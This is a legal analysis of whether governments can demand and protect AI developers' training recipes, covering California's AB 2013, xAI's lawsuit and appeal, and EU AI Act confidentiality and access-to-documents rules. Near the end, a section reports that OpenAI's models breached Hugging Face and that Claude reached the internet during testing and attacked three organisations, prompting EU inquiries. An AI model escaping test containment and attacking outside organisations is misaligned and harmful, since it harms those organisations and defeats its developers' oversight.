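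*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether the data includes personal information or protected intellectual property, and whether and why the developer cleaned it. A developer may give the number of data points as a range, and may use estimates for datasets that keep changing. The law covers models released since January 2022. It exempts models used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence models available only to federal bodies.

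These topics overlap most with item (b) of the example filing. AB 2013 doesn't require developers to disclose the proportions in the mixture, the reward functions or the training schedule. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out in a commentary that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be. A developer could describe a source as "licensed news articles" or name every publisher. The statute also sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

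### xAI's claim that the law takes its secrets

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before developers had to comply. In January it asked a federal judge to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. Competitors that learned its sources would go and acquire whatever they were missing, it said. The sizes would help them find gaps in their own training, and the cleaning methods would show what xAI had learned about which data works best.

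The company also said it protects this information by having employees sign confidentiality agreements, letting them open only the datasets they need and only while a project lasts, and running exercises that simulate security breaches.

xAI then argued that the law violated the Takings Clause, both as an automatic taking, because it destroyed the company's right to exclude others, and under the Penn Central test. California offered no way to compensate developers, so xAI said the state could not enforce the law against it at all. (The Tucker Act, which let Monsanto seek payment afterwards, applies only to the federal government.) The company also argued that the law violated the First Amendment and was too vague to obey.

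One footnote weakened xAI's takings argument. xAI had already posted a summary of its training data as a precaution, and it told the court that the summary revealed no trade secrets. If that summary satisfied AB 2013, the law had taken nothing. xAI replied that the state might find the summary inadequate and demand more. That was possible, since nobody knew how much detail the law required, but it meant xAI was objecting to an order California had not given.

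### Why the judge found the claim too general

Judge Jesus Bernal heard arguments on 23 February 2026. He then asked the state for a further filing, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, and ruled against xAI on 4 March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he found it difficult to conclude that xAI would probably win, because the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

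The motion supports his point. To show why sources matter, it said that many developers might train on legal data from court websites, while some might use less obvious sources or assemble their own collections of briefs. This explains why a developer might have a valuable secret, but the motion did not say that xAI had used such sources or assembled such a collection, and it did not identify a secret that the law would force xAI to publish.

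Trade secret law has long required owners to be more specific. Under the particularity requirement, an owner must describe its secret well enough to separate it from what people in the field already know. Otherwise a court can't tell whether the information is secret or whether the defendant took it. The requirement matters even more in a takings case, because a judge must know what property the government would take before deciding whether it owes compensation.

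This is a problem for developers, because describing a secret in a public court file may destroy it. But judges can accept such details under seal and limit who reads them. xAI itself pointed out that courts have issued protective orders for AI training data in other lawsuits. A developer could give the judge a sealed list of its sources, mark the ones competitors don't know about, and explain which part of AB 2013 would expose them.

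Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An order suspending a law requires more than that. He did not decide that training data can never be a trade secret, or that xAI will lose.

A developer that had filed its recipe with a regulator would have less trouble identifying its trade secret with particularity, because it could point to the pages in the filing that officials proposed to release. It would still have to prove that other laboratories did not know the same techniques.

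Together, the Oregon and California rulings leave a company little room to attack a disclosure law in general terms. PhRMA lost because it challenged every possible publication at once, and some might be harmless. When xAI challenged the law only as it applied to xAI, it had to prove what it would lose. A submitter's case would be strongest if officials had announced that they would publish a specific document.

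### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case is No. 26-1591. Its opening brief in May called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI still had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. It argued that the summaries help people compare AI systems and judge where a system's biases might come from. In its reply in September, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

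Outside groups filed briefs supporting California. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, argued that courts should be more lenient towards laws requiring accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed another brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

A panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Developers must comply with the law in the meantime, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

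The panel has to follow the Oregon decision unless the Supreme Court or a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges overrules it, but it could decide that xAI's case is different. Oregon keeps trade secrets off its website unless officials find that the public interest requires disclosure, and AB 2013 has no such step. Companies in Oregon had also been subject to a public-interest exception for decades, whereas xAI says that California protected its dataset secrets until this law. If the panel agrees that xAI has not identified a secret, however, it can reject the takings claim without deciding what a developer should have expected.

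The case may therefore have little bearing on confidential filings. California's summaries are meant for the public, so xAI's competitors can read them too, whereas a regulator that reads a recipe in confidence reveals nothing to competitors. Even a complete victory for xAI would not stop a government from demanding the recipe for its own use, though it would make it harder for the government to publish the recipe later.

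### Is AI a heavily regulated industry?

California told Bernal that, although generative AI is new, xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny". The Oregon decision gives this argument some support, because it took into account recent price-transparency laws as well as a century of drug regulation. Public concern about AI was widespread before xAI existed, and older laws already applied to parts of the business, since training data often includes copyrighted works and personal information. Several developers also say their models could be dangerous, which gives them reason to expect a government to ask how the models were made.

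The opposing argument is that AI lacks the long record of regulation that counted against Monsanto. xAI began developing models in the spring of 2023. The main federal attempt to collect reports from AI developers was an executive order that lasted little more than a year. If public anxiety about a new technology were enough, an industry would count as heavily regulated almost as soon as it existed, and no inventor in a controversial field could rely on secrecy. xAI made a version of this point to the Supreme Court, saying that under California's theory "no trade secret is safe".

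The better answer probably depends on the date. xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023 and Grok-2 in August 2024, before California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. When xAI assembled the data for those two models, no California law required it to describe the data publicly. By the time it released Grok-3 in February 2025, it knew about the requirement. A court that took expectations seriously could treat the older datasets more generously than the newer ones, much as the Supreme Court divided Monsanto's data by filing date. The parallel is imperfect because the Court looked at when Monsanto handed over its data, and xAI had handed over nothing before the law passed.

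"Heavily regulated" is also too broad a description when the secret is a full training recipe. Developers are used to publishing some safety results, and California now requires them to describe their training data, but neither practice gives them much reason to expect a government to publish their reward functions. A judge could distinguish reward functions from those disclosures by citing the Ninth Circuit's remark that expectations vary with the type of secret.

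A developer that files under an explicit statutory promise of confidentiality may not need to win this argument, because Monsanto could rely on the promise in the 1972 statute even though its industry was heavily regulated.

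## What does the EU AI Act let regulators demand, and what does Article 78 promise in return?

US law on trade secrets filed with regulators developed around products such as pesticides, medicines and aircraft, and courts would have to adapt it to a training recipe. The European Union has a law written for AI. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand that documentation and more through its AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives such information in applying the Act to respect its confidentiality.

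### What a developer has to write down

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer in the example might therefore argue that its code completer is not a general-purpose model, so these duties do not apply. Officials would then need evidence of what else the model can do.

For models that meet the definition, the European Commission's *Article 53* lists the developer's duties as they stand after the July 2026 amendments. The developer must keep technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. The duty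 to inform other companies is subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the duty to the authorities is not, so a developer cannot refuse the AI Office merely because the answer is secret. Article 78 governs the confidentiality of whatever the authorities receive.

*Annex XI* of the Act sets out the minimum contents of the documentation. The table compares the annex with the example filing, using the online copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

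| Item in the example filing | What the annex requires | What it does not clearly require |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Architecture and size | Architecture, number of parameters and design specifications | A blueprint detailed enough to rebuild the model |
| (b) Data mixture with sources | Type and origin of the data, number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them | The share of the mixture from each source |
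| (c) Reinforcement learning tasks and reward functions | Training methods, key design choices and what the model is "designed to optimise for" | The tasks themselves and the code that scored them |
| (d) Training schedule and settings | Design of the training process, training time and other relevant details | The exact order of the stages and every numerical setting |
| (e) Total compute | Computational resources, such as the number of operations | Nothing further |
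| (f) Safety test results | Evaluation results, with detailed testing strategies for models with systemic risk | Raw records of each test |

The annex touches on all six items, but it mostly requires descriptions of them, whereas the example filing contains the items themselves. A developer could try to meet the requirement on optimisation with one sentence about producing correct code, which would not help a regulator who suspects that the model is an agent.

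The annex goes further than the example filing in one respect, by requiring the rationale and assumptions behind the key design choices. An honest rationale may include negative knowledge, such as which alternatives failed.

Some models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Their developers must also describe in detail, where applicable, how they adapted the model, including through alignment and fine-tuning. This requirement would cover much reinforcement learning. The Commission can amend the annex as technology develops, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. It could therefore add reward functions to the list without a new Act.

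### What the Code of Practice adds

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, developers may rely on the Code to show that they meet their Article 53 duties. Developers that do not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

The Code's transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, matters more for training recipes. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a report on each such model around the time of its release, including a high-level description of how they trained it. The AI Office therefore routinely receives some information that Article 53 lets a developer keep until someone asks for it.

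More than 25 companies have signed, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Anthropic signed too. In July 2025 Meta refused, and xAI agreed only to the safety and security chapter.

The Code is less settled on AI agents, which are what worries the regulator in the example. In its published answers about the Act, the European Commission calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary and says the technology is changing fast.

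### What officials can ask for beyond the documentation

The European Commission would probably use Article 91 of the Act to obtain item (c) in full. Under that article, the Commission may request the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing whether the developer complies with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.

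The developer could dispute whether its reward functions are necessary. Its argument would be weaker if the model posed systemic risks, because the Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks. Officials could answer that they cannot judge a risk assessment for an agent without knowing what its training rewarded.

If documents are not enough, or if officials are investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

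Under these rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, as long as the access suits the objectives of the evaluation.

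It is unclear whether "source code" includes the reward functions, the code that scored the model during training. That code shaped the model but is not part of the finished product, and Article 92 provides for access to the model. The Commission could cite the reference to employees' access in favor of including it, since some employees can open the training code. Officials could avoid the argument by requesting the reward functions under Article 91.

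If officials get access through the developer's own systems, the code and weights may stay on the developer's computers. But the Commission may order the developer to switch off logs that could track what officials look at, where the evaluation's confidentiality requires it. The developer would also use such logs to notice someone copying its recipe.

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office inspection powers over certain AI systems. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and records, and question its staff. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, describes these as powers over providers of general-purpose models. The text that Parliament adopted, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), refers to AI systems, meaning products rather than the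 models inside them. The powers could still affect a developer that sells a product built on its own model. In such an inspection, the developer could not count on being able to show officials its recipe without giving them a copy.

### Who has to keep the secret

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* reproduces Article 78 in full. The article's first paragraph covers the Commission, the national authorities that check products on the market, and the notified bodies that certify some products before sale. It also covers "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". That phrase includes contractors and outside experts, most of whom fall outside the US Trade Secrets Act.

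These people must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and confidential business information, explicitly including source code. The developer would not need to prove that its total compute or its list of data sources is a trade secret, because either could count as confidential business information.

But the promise depends heavily on other laws. Officials must respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the EU's rules on public requests for documents. Article 78 also does not clearly limit how officials may use a secret themselves, and Monsanto lost its claim over the reuse of its oldest data because of the same gap. The Omnibus lets the AI Office use information it collects with its new powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the Act. Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, have no matching sentence. An official who told a competitor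 how another developer's reward functions worked would plainly breach Article 78, but it is less clear that an official would breach it by steering the competitor away from an approach that had failed elsewhere.

### Necessity, security and deletion

The second paragraph of Article 78 is the most useful to a developer because it limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. This gives a developer grounds to offer the reward functions for a few disputed tasks instead of all of them. If the Commission insisted, though, the developer would have to comply or risk a fine while it challenged the request in court.

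Authorities must also have adequate and effective cybersecurity, which matters because hackers have broken into EU bodies before. The Act sets no technical standard, so a developer cannot tell from Article 78 whether officials will store its recipe on an isolated computer or an ordinary office network.

Finally, authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. A deleted recipe cannot leak or be obtained by request. This is an advantage over US agencies' confidentiality rules, which do more to restrict disclosure than to limit how long agencies keep files.

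The Commission could nevertheless keep a recipe for a long time. Under its procedural rules, it has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the infringement if it was continuous. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten, and time spent in court does not count. If an infringement ended in 2027, the Commission might still be able to impose a fine in 2037, and could argue that it needed the recipe as evidence until then. The recipe would probably have little commercial value by then.

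### Sharing with other authorities and other countries

Much of Article 78's third paragraph concerns AI that police, border and asylum authorities use. When those authorities developed the system themselves, its technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or a copy. Private developers don't get these protections, although their training recipes might interest a foreign intelligence service just as much.

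For everyone else, sharing is fairly easy, because the fourth paragraph preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The AI Office could therefore pass a recipe to a national authority that had a legal reason to receive it. The paragraph also leaves intact any duty to provide information under national criminal law.

The fifth paragraph of Article 78 lets the Commission and member states send confidential information to regulators outside the EU where necessary, provided the receiving country has a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The article sets no test for adequacy and does not require officials to notify the developer or ask its consent. An American developer's recipe could therefore reach a regulator in a third country whose courts and public records law the developer had never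 considered.

### The exceptions for journalists and whistleblowers

The protection of trade secrets does not apply in the cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive. That article was written as a set of defences for people whom a company sues. It protects disclosure:

- in the exercise of freedom of expression and information, including media freedom;
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if the person acted to protect the general public interest;
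- by workers to their representatives, where the representatives need the information to do their job; and
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

Suppose an AI Office employee discovers that the developer lied about training its code completer as an agent, and tells a journalist. The employee could invoke the exception for revealing wrongdoing and the journalist could invoke media freedom, but neither defense would automatically succeed. A court might accept that the public needed to know about the lie but not that it needed to know the reward functions.

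The exception for legitimate interests is the hardest to predict, because many laws recognise different interests. Article 78 does not specify how the exception works when the person disclosing the secret is a public official with a separate duty of silence. The exceptions apply only to the part of Article 78 that protects intellectual property and business secrets, so even when one applies, an official might still have to keep a document confidential to protect an investigation.

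### When the promise took effect

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, but its final article lists Article 78 among the exceptions that applied a year earlier, according to the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Audiovisual Observatory also gives the 2025 date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* incorrectly gives the general date.

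The duty to document general-purpose models began on the same day. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines began a year later. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* argued, contrary to widespread reports, that the investigatory powers did not fully apply in 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 78 therefore already protected developers that volunteered information in the first year, before the Commission could demand it.

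Article 78 still has its original wording. The Digital Omnibus amends Article 77 and then Article 95, but nothing in between, and an online guide to the Act, *Article 78*, confirms that the text is unchanged.

### If someone breaks the promise

Article 78 sets no penalty for breaching confidentiality. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to their providers and can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. An official who leaks a recipe faces consequences under the law on the EU's institutions.

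Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's founding treaties, forbids officials from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies, even after they leave their jobs. In a 2006 case about Bank Austria, the EU's General Court identified three conditions for this protection. The information must be known to only a limited number of people, its disclosure must be liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake must objectively deserve protection. The reward functions and training schedule would easily meet all three. A failed safety test in item (f) might not meet the third condition if the developer mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

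Under the EU's staff rules, an official who breaches this duty deliberately or through negligence faces disciplinary penalties, from a written warning to removal from post. Criminal punishment depends on national law. Officials also have immunity for what they do in an official capacity, unless their institution waives it.

The Commission's outside experts must also respect Article 78 and professional secrecy, and maintain security protocols during their appointment. When appointing an expert, the Commission considers any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not require experts to wait before working for a competitor afterwards. The Commission may end the appointment of an expert who fails to protect the information, but that would do little for a developer whose recipe had already leaked.

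**Damages from the EU.** A developer has a clearer route to compensation in the EU than in the United States, where it must first overcome sovereign immunity. Article 340 of the same treaty requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause while performing their duties. The developer must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to give it rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. Where officials have little or no discretion, an ordinary breach can be serious enough.

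The Commission has lost such a case. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug maker Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about his employer's anticompetitive practices. The Commission later gave Roche copies of documents that helped the company identify him, and Switzerland prosecuted him. In 1985 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held the Commission liable for breaching its duty of confidentiality. It awarded Adams half his losses because he had also been careless.

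Adams could show where the documents came from, but a developer whose methods turned up in a competitor's model would find it much harder to show how the competitor got them. The competitor might have discovered them independently, or hired one of the developer's engineers. If the Commission, a national authority and several experts had all read the recipe, the developer would also have to work out which of them leaked it, possibly without the logs that the Commission had told it to switch off. If a national authority leaked it, the developer would normally have to sue that authority's country in the country's own courts.

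### When a competitor is under investigation

The Commission's new procedural rules create another risk, because companies facing a fine have a right to see the evidence. If the AI Office investigated another developer, it might use the example filing to show how careful companies design their rewards. That developer would receive the documents mentioned in the Commission's preliminary findings, with business secrets blacked out, but its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally see the whole file unredacted.

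These advisers must agree not to show the documents to their client, and may use them only for that case or related proceedings. If one of them takes a job with the client or one of its competitors during the investigation or within three years after it, the adviser and the client must tell the Commission. The adviser must also confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. These rules work well for a price list, but an engineer who has read another laboratory's training schedule will remember the useful parts, even with the best intentions. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to its owner outweighs the accused company's need to see it. A developer would have good reason to ask for this treatment for items (b), (c) and (d).

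Volunteering the recipe weakens the developer's position, because anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for formal proceedings agrees to this kind of access. The older US rules made volunteered information easier to protect.

The Commission can also set a deadline for the developer to identify its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the developer misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides that something is not secret, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it, the developer has one week to object. The Commission then issues a reasoned decision and must wait at least another week before disclosing the material.

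That interval gives the developer time to ask the General Court to suspend the decision, much as a submitter in the United States can bring a reverse-FOIA suit. The idea comes from a 1986 case in which the Commission had given the chemical company AKZO's documents to a competitor that had complained about AKZO. The Court of Justice ruled that AKZO should first have had a chance to go to court. If the judges uphold the decision to disclose, the developer will probably get nothing, since Article 340 generally compensates for unlawful conduct. The power to disclose in an overriding interest therefore resembles the reservations that defeat compensation claims in the United States.

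These safeguards apply to documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings. The Commission can also demand information before it opens proceedings, when only the general confidentiality duties in Article 78 and the treaty protect the developer. Its first inquiries are still at that stage.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies.

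The Commission sent each company a request for information that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation.

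Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The scope of the exclusion matters because training recipes are often most valuable before a model's release. If the exclusion is broad, a developer could refuse to hand over a recipe until the model was on the market.

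The reported questions concern the breaches rather than how the companies trained their models, so Article 78 has not yet been tested on a full training recipe. They do illustrate the main objection to strong confidentiality, which is that outsiders cannot see the replies and so cannot tell whether the companies answered fully or whether the Commission understood them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a need to weigh investigations against constitutionally protected commercial confidentiality. It also warns that AI companies arrange their operations to exploit differences between countries' rules, though the Act's broad scope limits this.

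The European Commission's *Recital 167* justifies secrecy on the grounds that it supports "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. The same reasoning applies to developers. An engineer who expects competitors to read a document will write a vaguer one, and the rationales and assumptions that the annex requires are of little use unless they are candid.

The objection applies less to the regulator's own access, because Article 78 mostly restricts who else may read a document. It also limits requests to strictly necessary data, which a developer could use to delay officials, but officials can still demand the reward functions if they can explain why they need them. Article 78 is a greater obstacle to researchers and journalists who might check the Commission's work. The Omnibus partly addresses this for AI systems by requiring the AI Office to publish the main content of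 its non-compliance decisions while protecting confidential information. Publishing similar decisions about models could let the public learn that a supposed code completer was an agent without revealing the rewards that made it one.

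## Could outsiders obtain the recipe from the European Commission?

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect a developer's secrets in line with other EU law, which includes a public right to see documents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001), the EU's counterpart to FOIA, covers every document the Commission holds, including those it receives from companies, so it would cover a training recipe in the AI Office's files.

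### Who can ask, and when the Commission must refuse

Any EU citizen, EU resident or company with its registered office in the EU can request a document from the Commission without giving a reason. A Californian competitor could therefore request the recipe through its Dublin subsidiary. Companies do use this right. *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (Stockebrandt, 2020) reports that the agency received 822 requests in 2018 and that about 47% of requesters were pharmaceutical companies.

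The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer a request. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and can then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies but cannot overrule them.

Article 4(2) of the regulation contains the two exceptions that matter most to a developer. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit. Neither exception applies if there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

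The US rule is almost the reverse. Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a secret without requiring it to, and judges do not weigh the public interest in disclosure when they apply it. In the EU, officials have no discretion to release a document that an exception protects, but a requester can argue that the public's need to know outweighs the harm. Seife, the science writer who wanted the FDA's drug files, could have made that argument in Europe, though he might still have lost because it has rarely succeeded. In *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, Wyatt criticises how EU courts have interpreted this public-interest override.

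A separate exception for public security has no override. It could protect any parts of item (f), the safety test results, that describe how testers got the model to help with a weapon.

### Refusing a whole file at once

Officials normally have to examine each requested document and explain how its release would cause harm. For some kinds of file, the EU courts let them skip this step and presume that release would be harmful. Lawyers call this a general presumption of confidentiality. It saves the Commission from going through thousands of pages line by line, and from describing a secret to justify withholding it.

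The Court of Justice accepted such a presumption for files on State aid (government support for companies) in 2010, in a case about the German glassmaker Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists others that the courts have since accepted for merger reviews, disputes in which the Commission accuses a member state of breaking EU law, and current anti-fraud investigations. A similar presumption covers cartel files. In all these procedures, the law gives outsiders no right to see the file and binds the Commission to confidentiality, restrictions that would be pointless if anyone could get the same papers through an access request.

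The courts have refused to extend the presumption to every regulator. The General Court (2018) noted that it had found no presumption for chemicals authorisation files, because the chemicals law does not restrict the use of those documents. According to a guide by the European Ombudsman, the European Central Bank cannot rely on one for its supervision of banks either. Even where a presumption exists, a requester can try to show that it does not cover a particular document.

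### Would an AI Act file qualify?

No EU court appears to have ruled on this yet. The Commission could not demand information from AI developers until August 2026, so there has been little time for a dispute. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes three Ombudsman inquiries into AI that were open in 2026, and none concerned access to a developer's file.

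The closest decision is about X, the social media platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and send the Commission a report. X sent its first report in September 2023, and a journalist asked for it two weeks later. The Commission refused, at first to protect X's commercial interests. It opened an investigation into X in December and later argued that the report was covered by a general presumption against disclosure.

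The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found in November 2025 that this was maladministration. Her main reason was that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish these reports, with redactions, whether or not the Commission is investigating, so X could not expect the whole report to stay secret. The Commission rejected her recommendation to assess the report individually. It said that disclosure would undermine its dialogue with platforms, and that the wish to scrutinise X's compliance was a private interest. Anjinho replied in her *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) that platforms have a legal duty to cooperate and that the risks they create concern society as a whole. She closed the case in May 2026 with her finding unchanged, but she could not make the Commission review the report.

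Her reasoning would be less useful to someone seeking a training recipe. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but not the technical documentation they prepare for officials. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules that let only the accused company and its advisers see the Commission's file. Together with Article 78, these restrictions look much like the competition rules that led the courts to accept a presumption, so the courts would probably accept one for AI Act investigations too.

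Adding AI files to the Commission's list of documents presumed confidential would not protect them if the courts disagreed, because the General Court has held that the Commission's internal rules must stay within the 2001 regulation. The rules of procedure that the European Commission (2024) adopted in December 2024 include such a presumption for Digital Services Act cases. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that no Court of Justice ruling supports it. Two legal challenges to the rules were pending in November 2025.

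### How specific an objection must be

Without a presumption of confidentiality, the developer would have to justify keeping each passage of its recipe confidential. The Court of Justice required this of two drug companies in January 2020, when it ruled for the first time on access to files that companies had submitted to get a medicine approved.

One of them, PTC Therapeutics, makes Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In July 2015 another pharmaceutical company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for the report on the main clinical study behind Translarna's approval. PTC insisted that the entire report was confidential and refused to suggest redactions. The EMA itself removed batch numbers, details of materials and equipment, exploratory tests, a method of measuring the drug's concentration, and references to discussions with the US regulator about the study's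 design, then decided to release the rest. The second case, brought by MSD Animal Health and a related company, mainly concerned toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

The companies argued that a general presumption of confidentiality covered their reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains that this argument failed because an agency does not have to apply a presumption and can always choose to examine a document individually. So even if the courts accept a presumption for AI Act files, an AI developer could not force the Commission to use it.

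The companies also lost on commercial harm. The Court accepted that competitors might misuse the data, but a general warning of this was not enough. Before the agency decides, a company has to identify the passages it wants to protect, explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data in them, and show how disclosure would foreseeably harm its interests. PTC offered witness statements after the decision, but the judges could consider only what the EMA had known when it decided.

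That leaves little time. PTC learned of the request on 13 October 2015, and the EMA made its decision six weeks later. Stockebrandt considers the burden disproportionate because companies have to classify large files in advance in case someone asks for them. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the Court, had also recommended overturning the earlier judgment against PTC. The opposing argument is that the company knows best which passages are valuable. A recipe is also much shorter than a drug application, so a developer could reasonably prepare its objections when it files.

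The American court in Seife's case ruled the opposite way on similar reports about another drug for the same disease. The two courts applied different laws, and the evidence also differed. Sarepta, the manufacturer, had explained how competitors could use its reports, while PTC had given the EMA no comparable explanation.

PTC did delay the release. In July 2016 the president of the General Court suspended the EMA's decision while the case continued, and the agency's appeal against the suspension failed. A developer would need the same kind of order, because it could not make a published recipe secret again. The 2001 regulation leaves copyright in released documents intact, but copyright would protect only the recipe's text and code, so a competitor could still use the methods.

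### Why the pesticide rule probably stops short of a recipe

Under a 2006 EU regulation on environmental information, the public interest automatically outweighs a company's commercial interests when the information "relates to emissions into the environment". This rule does not apply in investigations.

The rule decided a dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. EFSA had relied partly on unpublished industry studies that the cancer agency had not seen. Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for those studies. It released the raw data and findings but withheld the methods and the discussion of the results, saying that disclosure might seriously harm the companies that owned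 the studies.

In *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019), which Monsanto joined on EFSA's side, the General Court annulled that refusal for the 12 studies the politicians considered most important. Farmers release glyphosate into the environment whenever they use it, and the studies examined its effects on people's health. The studies therefore related to emissions, even though they were done on rats and mice in laboratories. This meant EFSA could not rely on commercial interests, and the judges did not have to weigh those interests against the public interest in disclosure.

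A developer might worry about this precedent because the studies' owners wanted to keep their methods secret, but a training recipe explains how to build a model, not what the model releases into air, water or soil. Training uses electricity, and generating it often causes emissions, but the Court of Justice has said that even a direct link to emissions is not enough for the rule to apply. Otherwise the rule would leave little protection for business secrets.

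The strongest case for applying the rule would concern a model's energy consumption, which the AI Act also requires developers to document. A requester could argue that this figure shows how much carbon dioxide the training produced. The developer could answer that it measures electricity use, and that emissions depend on how the electricity was generated. If the requester won, an engineer could use the figure to roughly estimate total compute, item (e), but could not work out the reward functions from it.

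### The example filing during an investigation

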